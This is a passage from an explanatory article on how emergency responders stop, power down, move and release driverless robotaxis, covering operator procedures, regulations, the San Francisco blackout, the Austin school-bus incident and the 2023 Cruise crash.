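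If fire crews could fit a lock from outside, a crew that left for another emergency with the key would strand the car. In a factory, the employer may remove an absent worker's lock after checking that the worker is no longer on site. A robotaxi company could follow a similar rule, but it would need someone at the vehicle to check.

### Keeping the ADS from driving

In Waymo's Jaguar, an open door, a deployed airbag, Park or the parking brake prevents autonomous driving. The gear selector and parking brake do not respond to a person while the ADS is active, so only opening a door is much use to a crew that arrives then. If the doors are locked, Waymo's staff can unlock them remotely, or the crew can break a window. Waymo wants at least one door kept open until the crew has switched the car off or cut the 12-volt supply.

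The start-stop button doesn't work in autonomous mode either. The crew first has to telephone Waymo or press one of the "disengage" buttons on the steering wheel. These buttons only start a call. Waymo staff may ask for identification before they authorise manual mode. The crew can confirm the change by trying to shift gear.

This took nearly a minute at the Austin shooting in March 2026, where a robotaxi was blocking an ambulance. An officer already in contact with Waymo disengaged the ADS and drove the car into a parking garage, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes. The ambulance found another route, and police said the delay had no serious consequences.

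Some of Motional's cars in Nevada have a more direct control (Motional, 2026). A crew chocks the wheels, gets in, checks that the car is in Park and presses a red button between the front seats, which ends autonomous mode without a telephone call. The crew then switches off the ignition and, if that fails, disconnects the negative 12-volt cable to prevent an accidental restart. These further steps are needed because the button only stops the ADS from driving, and the rest of the car stays powered until somebody switches it off. Motional also warns that not every vehicle has the button.

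A crew that stops a Tesla Model Y robotaxi can speak to staff through the car. Opening a door causes the car to park, but the crew should then wait for Tesla to confirm that autonomous mode is off. The mode stays active when the car is parked or idle, so a lack of movement does not show that it has ended. The crew can also check the front screen, where the words SELF-DRIVING disappear when the mode ends. The procedure is much the same for a Cybercab, but its microphones and speakers are in the door pillars.

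Under Zoox's *Law Enforcement Interaction Plan* (2025), crews cannot end autonomous mode themselves. Only a remote operator or a trained Zoox team at the scene can do so. Crews can check the vehicle's state from outside by looking at the coloured lights on its body. Green means the vehicle is in autonomous mode, and purple means that the mode is off but the high-voltage system is on.

### Cutting the power

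A crew needs tools, but not Tesla's permission, to cut the first responder loop on a Model Y. The loop is under the bonnet. If the bonnet will not open, the crew can break a small fixed window at the right rear and cut the loop behind the trim.

The Cybercab is harder to disable. While its low-voltage system is working, the only method in the guide for opening the bonnet is to ask Tesla's staff, who do it remotely or send a team if that fails. If the system is dead, a crew can release the latch with an external 48-volt supply, but 12 or 16 volts will not work. A second loop lies behind two steel panels at the door pillar. Tesla acknowledges that this loop can be difficult to reach from outside and suggests cutting through the cabin trim instead. A crew that could not reach Tesla by telephone would have to make that cut with the car still live.

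According to Zoox's plan, updated in September 2025, responders cannot disable the high-voltage system, the 12-volt supply or the airbags. If an airbag deploys, the vehicle automatically disconnects its high-voltage batteries, and the voltage drops to a safer level within five seconds. If no airbag deploys, Zoox's staff have to disconnect the batteries.

This arrangement gives the least protection in a slow collision with a person. The impact may be too light to set off an airbag, which could leave the motors powered while the crew reaches under the vehicle. Zoox disables autonomous mode after a collision but warns that the system may not detect minor contact, such as with small or soft objects. If the contact goes undetected, the crew depends on a remote operator because it has no control of its own.

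Slashdot's *Tens of Thousands of US Emergency Workers Trained*, which summarises a Washington Post report, says that responders could not yet shut a Zoox off manually but that the company was working on it. EVwire reports that a 2026 redesign added a speaker and microphone to the door interface so that responders can talk to Zoox's staff. This does not let them shut the vehicle off. Zoox may since have added a manual shut-off, but this is unconfirmed.

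The table lists the procedures for the five vehicles. The operators publish few timings, so most entries in the time column cover only part of the work.

| Vehicle | Who can use the control | Time | What stays energised | Return to service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo Jaguar | Anyone can open an unlocked door. Staff authorise manual mode. A crew with tools can cut the 12-volt supply. | Nearly a minute to take manual control in Austin | After the cuts, the high-voltage battery and the driving system's own 12-volt battery | Staff check with police after a traffic stop. Cut cables need repair. |
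| Tesla Model Y | Staff disable autonomous mode. A crew with tools can cut the loop. | Two minutes' wait after the last cut | After the loop cut, the low-voltage system. After a full shutdown, the high-voltage battery. | The crew removes chocks and cage and tells Tesla. Staff re-enable the mode. A cut loop needs repair. |
| Tesla Cybercab | As for the Model Y, but staff open the bonnet | Two minutes' wait after the last cut, plus the time to reach the loop | As for the Model Y | Through Tesla's staff. A cut loop needs repair. |
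| Motional Ioniq 5 | Anyone inside, where the button is fitted | Probably seconds once inside | After the button, every circuit. After the 12-volt cable, the high-voltage battery. | The crew hands the car to Motional's staff, on site or by telephone. |
| Zoox | Zoox's remote operators or its team on site | As long as it takes to reach them | Without a deployed airbag, possibly every circuit. After a crash, low voltage for about five minutes. | Through Zoox's staff. The crew has no cut or switch to undo. |

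Waymo's guide for the Jaguar dates from March 2025, and its newer vehicle, the Ojai, has a separate guide. A crew in a city with several operators may therefore have to remember half a dozen procedures. Trefz, Ivie and colleagues (2025) catalogued such plans for the Texas transport department in *First Responder Interactions with Automated Vehicles* and produced a guide to help crews recognise the vehicles. Waymo says more than 35,000 responders from over 150 agencies have attended its training in person, but attendance does not show how many would remember the steps a year later, at night, with somebody trapped.

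### What the crew loses with the power

Cutting the power makes a car safer to reach under but often harder to work with. When a crew cuts the Cybercab's low-voltage supply, the outside microphones and speakers stop working, so Tesla advises having another way to talk to its staff. The doors become heavy and no longer stay open by themselves. The supply also powers the exterior lights, so cutting it can leave a dark car in a traffic lane, which is a new hazard for the drivers behind.

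Cutting the power can also block access to parts of the vehicle. The Jaguar's rear liftgate has an electric latch, which is one reason to follow Waymo's instruction to open the bonnet, the boot and all the doors before cutting the 12-volt cables. A crew that cuts the cables first may have to force its way to equipment it needs.

Losing low-voltage power also makes a car harder to tow. A Jaguar needs 12-volt power to leave Park or release its parking brake. Tesla's cars apply the parking brake if the low-voltage supply fails, and the Model Y's Tow Mode, which lets the wheels turn, will not start without that supply. A crew can't just drag a Tesla away, because its motor generates electricity when the wheels spin. Tesla warns of overheating and, if parts are exposed, a risk of shock even after a crew has cut the loop. In Tow Mode, the Model Y may roll no more than about 10 metres, at up to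 5 km/h, for instance while a winch pulls it onto a truck.

Even Zoox's team at the scene cannot release the parking brake on one of its vehicles, so the tow crew has to put skates (small wheeled platforms) under all four tyres and winch the vehicle onto a flatbed. Skates work without electrical power, so tow trucks in any city with driverless vehicles should probably carry them.

The crew can avoid many of these problems by isolating the high-voltage system first and leaving low voltage on until it has finished with the doors, lights and voice link. A full shutdown is still necessary in some cases, for example when rescuers are cutting close to low-voltage wiring. The crew should then set up its own warning lights and agree on a telephone number with the operator before it shuts off the low voltage.

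### When responders need the vehicle moved

In many incidents nobody is trapped but the vehicle is in the way, and switching it off makes the problem worse. On 20 June 2026 an empty Zoox vehicle drove through heavy smoke into an active fire scene, stopped, and then reversed under a remote worker's guidance, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). Switching it off where it stopped would have left it among the firefighters.

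Manual mode does not always work. On 9 September 2023 a driver who may have been drunk ran a stop sign in Austin and hit a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. Cruise's own employees could not put the car into manual mode, so somebody had to call a tow truck. Four days later, five Cruise cars got stuck at a crowded junction near an amphitheatre. After calling the company's hotline, responders were able to take manual control and steer the cars out one by one. "Not fast, but it worked," fire officials wrote in reports quoted by Axios' *Austin emergency officials grapple with autonomous vehicles*.

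The reports contain no explanation of why manual mode failed in the first case. A collision can damage the electronics it needs, so manual mode is more likely to be available after a software problem than after a crash. Responders should plan for a tow whenever a vehicle has hit something.

By 2026, moving stalled Waymo cars had become routine enough for officials to complain about it. Mary Ellen Carroll, who heads San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, testified that police and firefighters were having to do it themselves, Futurism reports. Briefly's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos* reports that one staff member who phoned Waymo during the December 2025 power cut spent nearly an hour on hold. California has since required calls to be answered within 30 seconds, but the rule does not limit how long it can take to move the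 car.

Six reported cases show that responders do this work, but not how much of their time it takes. The Machine Herald (2026), a machine-written news site, describes the cases, which the technology publication TechCrunch found through public records, body-camera footage and interviews. Waymo had not disclosed the total number of cases across its ten cities, or how often its own roadside crews had solved the problem first.

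A Tesla representative can drive a Model Y remotely, or put it in Neutral or Tow Mode so that the crew can push it a short distance. If that is not possible, an officer can ask for control and drive it. An officer who has already immobilised the car has to remove the chocks before it is moved, and Tesla tells crews to immobilise it again afterwards. If airbags have deployed, nobody can drive the car, and the crew must not push it on its wheels unless Tow Mode will engage.

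An officer cannot drive an ordinary Cybercab away as the Austin officer drove the Waymo, because it has no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla can help the crew move it while it has low-voltage power, but after that it needs a tow. Such designs may become more common. PBS's *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* reports that NHTSA has also proposed allowing robotaxis without brake pedals, although the proposal was still pending. A city that allows these vehicles gives up a way of clearing the road that police have already had to use, and in return it could require the operator to keep a recovery crew within a set number of minutes.

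### Open controls and identity checks

Somebody will misuse an off control that anyone can reach. A passenger could press Motional's red button as a joke, and a thief could use an outside switch to stop a loaded truck on a quiet road. Zoox has a recorded message, labelled "Bad Actor", for hostile people around its vehicles. A remote operator can play it to tell them to keep away and that the vehicle is recording them.

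An identity check reduces misuse but adds points of failure. Before Tesla lets an officer drive a Model Y, the officer must be in uniform and show a badge or other official identification to a camera on the door pillar, and a representative must verify it. This requires a working camera, low-voltage power, a radio link and an available representative. A crash may disable the camera and the power, and a city-wide power cut can overload the radio link and the staff just when many cars are blocking the streets.

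The designs handle this best when they require identification to move the vehicle but not to shut it down. A firefighter needs no approval to cut the loop in a Model Y or press Motional's button. A false shutdown strands one car, which is less serious than giving a stranger control of it. Cutting a loop also takes tools and leaves obvious damage, which should deter most pranks. But a crew may hesitate to disable a car if it will then need repair, so a switch that does the same job without damage would be better.

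Motional uses a physical key instead of an identity check for manual driving. In driverless mode, the steering wheel and pedals do nothing. A responder who needs to move the car and cannot reach Motional's staff pulls the red button back up and turns a key in the centre console to "M". The ADS cannot engage while the switch is in that position. If the key can be removed in that position, a responder who keeps it also has a form of lockout. The method needs no telephone or camera, but the responder must be able to find the key.

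Fire services use standard keys to take control of lifts in many buildings. A similar key for driverless vehicles could turn an outside switch that opens the contactors but leaves the low-voltage supply on. A second position could release the parking brake so a crew could push or winch the vehicle, if moving it this way would not damage the motor. People would eventually copy the key, so it should never allow the vehicle to drive under its own power.

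## Reset and permission to move again

People may say they have "reset" a car without having decided that it may drive. A firefighter may use the word for turning an outside switch back on, a technician for clearing a fault code, and an engineer for rebooting a computer. A remote worker may also use it for telling a waiting car to carry on, which does include that decision.

### Four acts that share a name

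| Act | What it changes | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring a stop control | The button or switch no longer demands a stop | Whether the danger has passed |
| Clearing a latched fault | The inhibit from that fault no longer forbids movement | Whether the fault will return, and what happened while it lasted |
| Restarting software | Programs start afresh with empty working memory | Who or what was near the vehicle before the restart |
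| Releasing the vehicle | The ADS may drive once it finds a clear path | Whether the person who released it saw enough |

ISO 13850, the machinery standard on emergency stops, requires someone to reset the stop control deliberately, at the device that gave the stop command. The reset must not start the machine; it only permits a start, which takes a separate command. Factories keep these steps separate because the worker who twists the button free may be unable to see a colleague still clearing a jam on the far side of the machine.

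Clearing the condition that stopped an empty car should not by itself let the car move again. For example, some robotaxis cannot drive themselves while a door is open, and any passer-by can shut the door. The car should stay stopped after the door is shut, because the passer-by may not have looked under the car or known that the open door was preventing it from moving.

The car may drive only if it is released after people have restored the stop control, cleared the fault and restarted the programs. If they repeat any of these steps, the car needs a new release. If a remote worker releases the car while a fault still holds it, and the software stores that release, the car may set off when a technician clears the fault, with the technician still kneeling beside it. The release should also lapse within seconds if the car does not use it.

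### What a restart can erase

An ADS keeps a list of the objects around the vehicle, with the position and speed of each. When a pedestrian steps too close to the bumper for the sensors to detect, a well-designed ADS keeps that person on the list for a while. The list is usually stored in working memory, which a restart clears, so the ADS can restart with no record of a pedestrian who is still there.

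A restart can erase the ADS's record of a person its sensors can no longer see. Suppose a child crouches in front of a stationary car to fetch a ball, and the planning software freezes two seconds later. An engineer reboots it remotely, and after 90 seconds the programs are running, the self-checks pass and the fault has gone. The sensors show clear road ahead, as they did before the restart, but the ADS no longer has any record that a child disappeared from view and did not reappear. An ADS can also lose track of a person without a restart, as the Cruise car did with a pedestrian in 2023.

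The remedy is for the ADS to write the record continuously to storage that survives a loss of power, because a program cannot save anything once it freezes. Recording fifty objects at 100 bytes each, ten times a second, produces 50 kilobytes a second, far less than a single camera produces. If the record is missing or damaged after a restart, the car should stay inhibited.

Latched faults also need to survive a restart. If a latch is stored only in working memory, a reboot clears it, and an engineer who meant only to restart a program also removes an inhibit without noticing. A small separate controller could hold the latches through any restart of the main computers.

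A stored record goes out of date quickly. A person walking at 1.4 metres a second could be 126 metres away after 90 seconds, or could still be under the bumper. The record therefore cannot show where the person is now, only that somebody has to look before the car moves, either through a camera that covers the hidden space or on foot.

### Legal conditions for leaving a minimal risk condition

The EU's regulation on fully automated vehicles, 2022/1426, allows a vehicle to leave a minimal risk condition only after confirmation that its cause is gone. As Kröger and Brettin quote the rule, this confirmation comes from "self-checks of the ADS or/and" an on-board or remote operator. A manufacturer can therefore rely on self-checks alone. Some may have to, because under the definition that DGITM quotes, a vehicle has a remote intervention operator only "where applicable to the ADS safety concept".

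ISO's 2024 standard on minimal risk manoeuvres is stricter. According to Kröger and Brettin, it always requires human interaction with the system before a vehicle resumes operation after reaching a minimal risk condition (MRC). The standard covers light-duty vehicles, not heavy trucks, and manufacturers must follow it only where a law or contract requires it.

German and Swiss law both require a person to check the manoeuvre the ADS proposes for moving off, and either accept it or choose one of several. The laws differ when the ADS has no usable proposal. In Germany, the technical supervisor must suggest another manoeuvre if the stationary vehicle requests one, and the vehicle carries it out if the ADS accepts it. In Switzerland, only a driver on site may then move the vehicle.

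| Text | Who confirms | Can software alone release the vehicle? | If the ADS cannot leave by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU regulation 2022/1426 | ADS self-checks, an operator, or both | Yes | The manufacturer's manual gives the procedure |
| ISO 23793-1 | A person, always | No | No detailed procedure |
| German law | Technical supervisor | No | The supervisor suggests a manoeuvre, which the ADS may refuse |
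| Swiss law | Operator | No | A driver goes to the car |

If an empty car parks at 2 a.m. because fog has taken it outside its operational design domain (ODD), and the fog lifts at 4 a.m., under the EU rule the car could check its sensors and pull out on its own. Under ISO's standard, somebody has to act first, and in Germany or Switzerland that person has to approve the specific way the car will pull out. If a van has since blocked the car from the front, a German supervisor can suggest reversing, whereas a Swiss operator may have to send a driver.

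In this example, human approval takes only a few seconds of staff time for one car, but the workload is greater if the fog lifts for 300 cars at once.

The EU test covers only the cause of the stop, and adding a human check does not automatically fix this weakness. A car that stopped for fog could pass the test once the fog clears, even if someone has since sat down on the kerb with their legs in front of a wheel. Read literally, the test would also keep a car with a broken sensor in a flooding underpass, because the sensor is still broken. Kröger and Brettin found no rule for moving a vehicle whose fault persists. A better rule would require the cause to have gone before the car resumes its trip, but would permit a single short move to a named place if moving is less dangerous than staying.

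These conditions also do not cover most cases in which someone tells a stopped car to go. ISO does not treat a temporary stop inside the ODD as a minimal risk manoeuvre, so a car waiting at an unlit traffic light for a remote worker's answer has not reached an MRC in that sense, even though that answer allows it to move again.

### The United Nations regulation

In June 2026 the UN forum that sets vehicle standards approved the first global rules for automated driving systems, with common safety requirements and a shared validation method, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), an online catalogue of vehicle regulations, lists them as UN Regulation No. 185, for vehicle approval, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26.

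Under the treaty procedure described in a United Nations (2026) notice to member countries, the adopted regulation takes effect on the date in its own text, but it does not bind a country that objects or declines to apply it from that date. An operator therefore has to check each country separately, and national rules on release may still govern.

In the UN text, MRC stands for "mitigated risk condition". According to proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the text's driving requirements establish when a vehicle must reach an MRC, but not how it does so or what the end state is. The guidance describes a vehicle at a full stop with the parking brake on, and gives examples ranging from stopping in the lane to stopping in the nearest parking space.

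The regulation's terms also make it hard to identify who may release the vehicle. It refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only "remote termination", according to a proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* to add definitions of monitoring, assistance and intervention. A separate proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would clarify that "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" mean the same thing, namely help with a tactical decision while the ADS keeps the whole driving task. Neither term would then cover a remote driver who takes over the driving.

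SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal to revise the annex on reporting, points out that a manufacturer need not report an MRC that the vehicle reached in an unsafe place, or a conflict with other traffic while it stood there. This gap is serious because the regulation's drafters chose to rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests, a choice recorded in the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). If manufacturers do not report bad stopping places, the authorities will have little evidence on whether vehicles wait too long in them or leave too soon.

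### Staying, rejoining traffic or limping away

Kröger and Brettin address the decision that these texts leave to the operator. They begin with why the car stopped, because that determines what has to change before it can leave. Flash ice may melt within an hour, but a sensor damaged in a crash will stay damaged. If the radio link has failed, nobody can confirm anything remotely until it returns.

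Of the 27 reasons on the list, 17 are failures or changed conditions inside the operational design domain (ODD), such as a software error, a loss of internal power or a landslide. Four concern the limits of the ODD. The other six are events that the designers did not foresee or provide for, including combinations of events they had dismissed as too improbable. Two of the 27 involve the behaviour of people in the car, so they do not apply to a vehicle with no occupant.

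In two sessions with experts, the researchers drew a "scenario tree" for each of five causes, such as a failure of the internal power supply. At each branch, the group asked whether some condition held, and it continued until every branch reached an end state. Ten yes-or-no questions in a row can produce 1,024 branches, so the group had to make many assumptions to keep the trees manageable. The trees can reveal an outcome that nobody had planned for, but not how often it would occur, because the branches were not assigned probabilities.

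In most of the cases, the vehicle could begin its manoeuvre safely and reach an MRC. In some, it would have kept driving while breaking traffic rules or operating outside its design, so the two researchers asked whether someone should monitor vehicles continuously. Many branches ended with the car temporarily returning to traffic, sometimes with a partly defective ADS. Those cases are hard to reconcile with the EU rule, because the cause of the stop may remain.

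The remote operator has three options: leave the car where it is, return it to traffic, or let it "limp" to a better place at reduced capability. Kröger and Brettin compare these options by the car's position and the cause of the stop.

- In a motorway lane after a fault, the operator should find out whether the car can limp to the shoulder.
- In a motorway lane at an ODD limit, the operator should check at once, with very high priority, whether the trip can continue.
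- On a motorway shoulder, even a healthy car may do better to stay, because it would have to pull out into fast traffic.
- In a town, a car in the lane should move aside unless its fault makes the move more dangerous, and a car already at the roadside can usually wait for somebody to collect it.

The advice about the motorway shoulder is the least obvious, so here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose, as before, that each minute on the shoulder adds 1 unit of risk. Heavy rain has passed, pulling out adds 50 units, and there is a 10% chance that another downpour will force a second stop, which would add 200. The expected risk of rejoining is then 50 + 0.1 × 200 = 70 units. If a crew will collect the car within 40 minutes, waiting adds at most 40 units, so the car should stay. If the crew needs two hours, waiting adds 120 units, so the car should rejoin. A fuller calculation would include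 the risk to the crew, who also have to work beside the traffic and then pull out into it.

The study gives no values of this kind. Its diagram ranks the options only for illustration, and the researchers note that real measurements could change the order. The study also covers only private cars, where an occupant can describe a noise or a smell to the remote operator. An empty car has nobody to do this. Fleets have additional problems, such as a shoulder too short for several cars stopped together, but they also have crews and other vehicles that a private owner lacks.

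### Two checks through one set of sensors

A remote operator sees the scene mainly through the sensors of the vehicle that has just failed. EU rules require cameras that show the operator the cabin and the surroundings, but these are part of the same vehicle. Kröger and Brettin regard this dependence as a limit on the idea of sending a difficult decision back to a person.

A remote operator's check adds less protection if the operator relies on the same sensors as the automated driving system (ADS). If the ADS's self-check and the operator each overlook a hazard once in 100 cases, and their errors are independent, both miss it once in 10,000 cases. If mud on one camera causes all the errors, both miss it once in 100 cases. Real systems will fall between these two rates, and the manufacturer has to find out how often both checks miss the same hazard.

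An operator can get an independent view of the stopped car from another robotaxi passing by, a city traffic camera, a caller on the pavement or a crew. Only the crew can reliably look under the car, but a passing robotaxi may be enough for a routine stop.

Kröger and Brettin also expect more errors when an operator who has had little to do for hours suddenly has to understand a complicated scene, perhaps late in a shift and with incomplete data. They judge it technically feasible but very demanding for a better ADS to diagnose its own health and plan its own departure, and expect outside help to remain necessary while such vehicles are new. If the ADS prepares the diagnosis and the operator only approves it, the operator has less work but also less independent evidence.

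### The wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 on the clear morning of 12 January 2026, a remote assistant mistakenly cleared a Waymo car to pass a school bus in Austin. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out while children boarded. The assistant had good sensor images available, and nothing had failed. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, sets out the sequence.

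The empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the adjacent lane, and a fourth overtook the stationary Waymo. By then the Waymo had sent a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and an agent in Michigan answered "No". The Waymo and then the car behind it drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and nobody crashed.

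The ADS was right to stop, but the agent's answer led it to move again. The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent gave that answer. The agent may have thought the bus's signals were off because traffic was passing it. The question may also have contributed, because it asked about two facts at once. An agent who recognises a school bus but misses its lights has to answer "No", just as they would for a delivery van. Asking about the bus and its lights separately would take a few seconds longer but would show where the agent and the ADS disagreed.

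A mistaken "No" sent the empty car past children, while a mistaken "Yes" would only have kept it waiting unnecessarily. The ADS could therefore accept any agent's answer if it keeps the car stationary, but ask a second agent before accepting one that lets the car pass a possible school bus. It should also keep checking for the stop arms after it receives the answer.

Waymo had filed a recall a month earlier to update the software of 3,067 vehicles after its cars passed stopped school buses. An update cannot prevent an agent's mistake unless it changes how the ADS responds to the agent's answer. Every company that Senator Markey's office questioned claimed that its ADS would ignore dangerous remote advice, but the office concluded that the Austin investigation casts doubt on this.

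The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that, of Waymo's agents, only the Event Response Team, based in the United States, could move a stopped vehicle. But in Austin a one-word answer also set a stopped vehicle moving. In practice, anyone whose answer a stopped car is waiting for can release it, and a company's rules should reflect that.

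According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), none of the seven companies disclosed how often remote staff intervene, so outsiders cannot tell how rare such mistakes are.

### The San Francisco blackout

A confirmation can also fail because it arrives too late. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car sometimes sends a remote agent a request to confirm that it may go, and stays stopped until it gets an answer.

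Waymo (2026) gave the timeline in a filing to California's utilities regulator. Some signals had failed by noon, but its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark junctions and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and sped up its efforts to park the cars or recall them to depots.

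Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, under the regulator's definition, the car could not proceed without outside help. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. At most 63 required someone to retrieve the car, which is consistent with the figure of more than 60 that city officials gave at a hearing in March. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved.

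Waymo points out that the 1,593 stops overstate the problem with dark signals, because the total includes cars held up by ordinary traffic. But the count doesn't measure how many people each stop delayed. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and attributes some of the delays to a backlog of requests. The cars could therefore usually handle a dark signal. The weak point was the requests, which Waymo had introduced as a precaution when its fleet was small.

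### An illustrative queue

Such an event occupies N ÷ T × p × s agents, where N is the number of cars, T is the time between dark signals for each car, p is the share of those signals at which the car sends a request, and s is the time an agent needs for each request. For example, suppose a fleet has 800 cars, each car meets a dark signal every 3 minutes, and each request takes 30 seconds. The fleet then meets about 267 dark signals a minute.

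| Share of signals that lead to a request | Requests per minute | Agents occupied |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 | 13 |
| 25% | 67 | 33 |
| 50% | 133 | 67 |

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty in February 2026 to serve all its cities, including the Event Response Team, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). A blackout in one city would occupy almost all of them at a 50% request rate. They could probably handle a 10% rate, but the operator would need more than the calculated 13 agents free, because requests arrive in bursts and the calculation assumes that agents are never idle between requests.

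If there are too few agents, many cars end up stationary. Suppose that 40 agents are available and half the signals lead to a request. The agents can answer 80 requests a minute, so the queue grows until the cars still driving generate only 80 a minute. That happens when 480 cars are driving and 320 have stopped. Agents are dealing with 40 of the stopped cars, and the other 280 each wait about three and a half minutes for an agent. Waymo's median one-way delay to its agents abroad is a quarter of a second, so a faster network would not noticeably shorten the wait.

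These calculations do not reconstruct what happened in December. The example assumes far more encounters than the real average. At 267 a minute, the fleet would pass 7,000 dark signals in 26 minutes. Averaged over the eleven hours to 11 p.m., the 7,000 crossings come to fewer than 11 a minute, and five or six agents could have answered a request at every one. The backlog must have come from a sharp evening peak, slow answers, too few available agents or some combination of these. Waymo has not published the request rate or the number of agents on duty, which would be enough to identify the cause. The number of agents needed still rises in direct proportion to the request rate, and a blackout can raise that rate in every car at once.

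Human drivers react to a dark traffic signal in different ways, so some get through, whereas cars with the same software tend to get stuck together. In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Yoshida reports that Koopman calls this a common cause failure. Koopman adds that a system that copes 98% of the time still leaves 20 out of 1,000 cars in trouble.

### Fewer questions and better answers

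Waymo responded by reducing the number of requests. It added an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that its cars have more context. Chinmay Jain, the company's director of product management, told the city hearing that in a regional outage cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

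This removes the backlog because cars no longer wait for an agent's check. Whether that is safe depends on how often agents correctly told a car to wait. If they did so at one dark signal in 10,000, the check added little and the cars work better without it. If they did so at one in 100, a car would go when it should have waited at about 70 of 7,000 unassisted crossings. Waymo must have the records to calculate this rate, and a regulator could reasonably ask for it before accepting the change.

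An agent who has looked at a junction could also confirm the state of its signals for every car there, though each ADS would still check that its own path was clear. Requests from cars standing inside a junction should go to the front of the queue. Agents should always answer from a live view, because an image taken when the car joined the queue may be several minutes old.

The order of release matters when cars block each other. According to a Stanford CIS essay on the blackout, some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the street could mean moving particular cars first. Suppose car A is waiting behind B, and B behind C. An agent who handles requests in the order they arrive may release A and then B, though neither can move yet. Both permissions may have expired by the time C leaves. Software that maps which cars are blocking others would send C's request first, but this requires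 the operator to treat the stalled cars as a group.

Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules that guarantee backup remote staff for a catastrophic failure, according to Cyprus Mail. She and Koopman argue that operators should need further permits once their fleets exceed a certain size. Backup staff would have to be trained and already on shift somewhere, because the surge in San Francisco shut the service down in less than an hour.

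Koopman also proposes a full rehearsal in the city, similar to the full-scale emergency exercise that US airports must hold every three years. For robotaxis, the most useful rehearsal would be to switch off the traffic signals in a closed district at a busy hour, with the usual number of agents on duty and without warning them. The organisers could then time how long each car waits for an agent's answer, and include a few scenes in which the right answer is to keep the car stopped.

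## Moving after a collision: the Cruise, Zoox and Waymo cases

A stopped car can also start moving again without human approval if its software is designed to choose the next manoeuvre itself. On 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it moved again with her underneath.

Cruise (2024) released two investigations of the crash in a filing to California's utilities regulator. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined what the company had told officials, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's data. Koopman (2024) combined the two investigations' timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and looked for safety lessons, which were outside both firms' remit.

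Cruise commissioned both investigations and redacted large parts of Exponent's report. Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, points out that the company concealed even the number of cameras on the car. Koopman, who had no data beyond the two reports, advises readers to assume that both present Cruise as favorably as possible. The admissions in the reports are therefore more convincing than the defenses of the car's behavior.

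### From the green light to the final stop

The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light, with the Cruise car nearer the kerb. After the light turned green, a pedestrian started to cross the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane but stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof for 1.7 seconds, and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled, which is one reason Smith thinks it is incomplete to say only that a driverless car dragged a pedestrian.

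| Time from contact | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 s | The pedestrian steps onto the crossing | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 s | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 s | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 s | The Cruise car starts to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
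| 0 s | Its front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
| 1.78 s | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 s | It moves off again | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 3.8 s | Traction control activates | Moving |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect to the car | Moving |
| 5.8 s | A mismatch between the wheels triggers a second stop | Moving |
| 8.8 s | It comes to rest | 0 |

When the car moved the second time, it dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). A bystander called 911 about two minutes after the crash. Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors ever called the emergency services. Emergency crews arrived eight minutes after the crash and had to use the car's voice link to ask remote staff to keep it still.

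### Why the car moved again

Cruise's collision software detected an impact, estimated how serious it was, and selected a response. The estimate depended partly on what the car had hit and partly on whether the impact was at the front, rear or side. The software's mistake was misjudging where the pedestrian was. Its failure to identify her consistently made no difference at this stage, because it put every object that was not a motor vehicle into the same category as pedestrians.

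The software located an impact using the tracked object's position just before contact. The pedestrian was lying so close to the front of the car that the lidar could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software classified the collision as a side impact and as less severe. It selected an "outermost lane stop", which pulls the car over to the edge of the road, instead of an emergency stop, which would have kept the car where it was.

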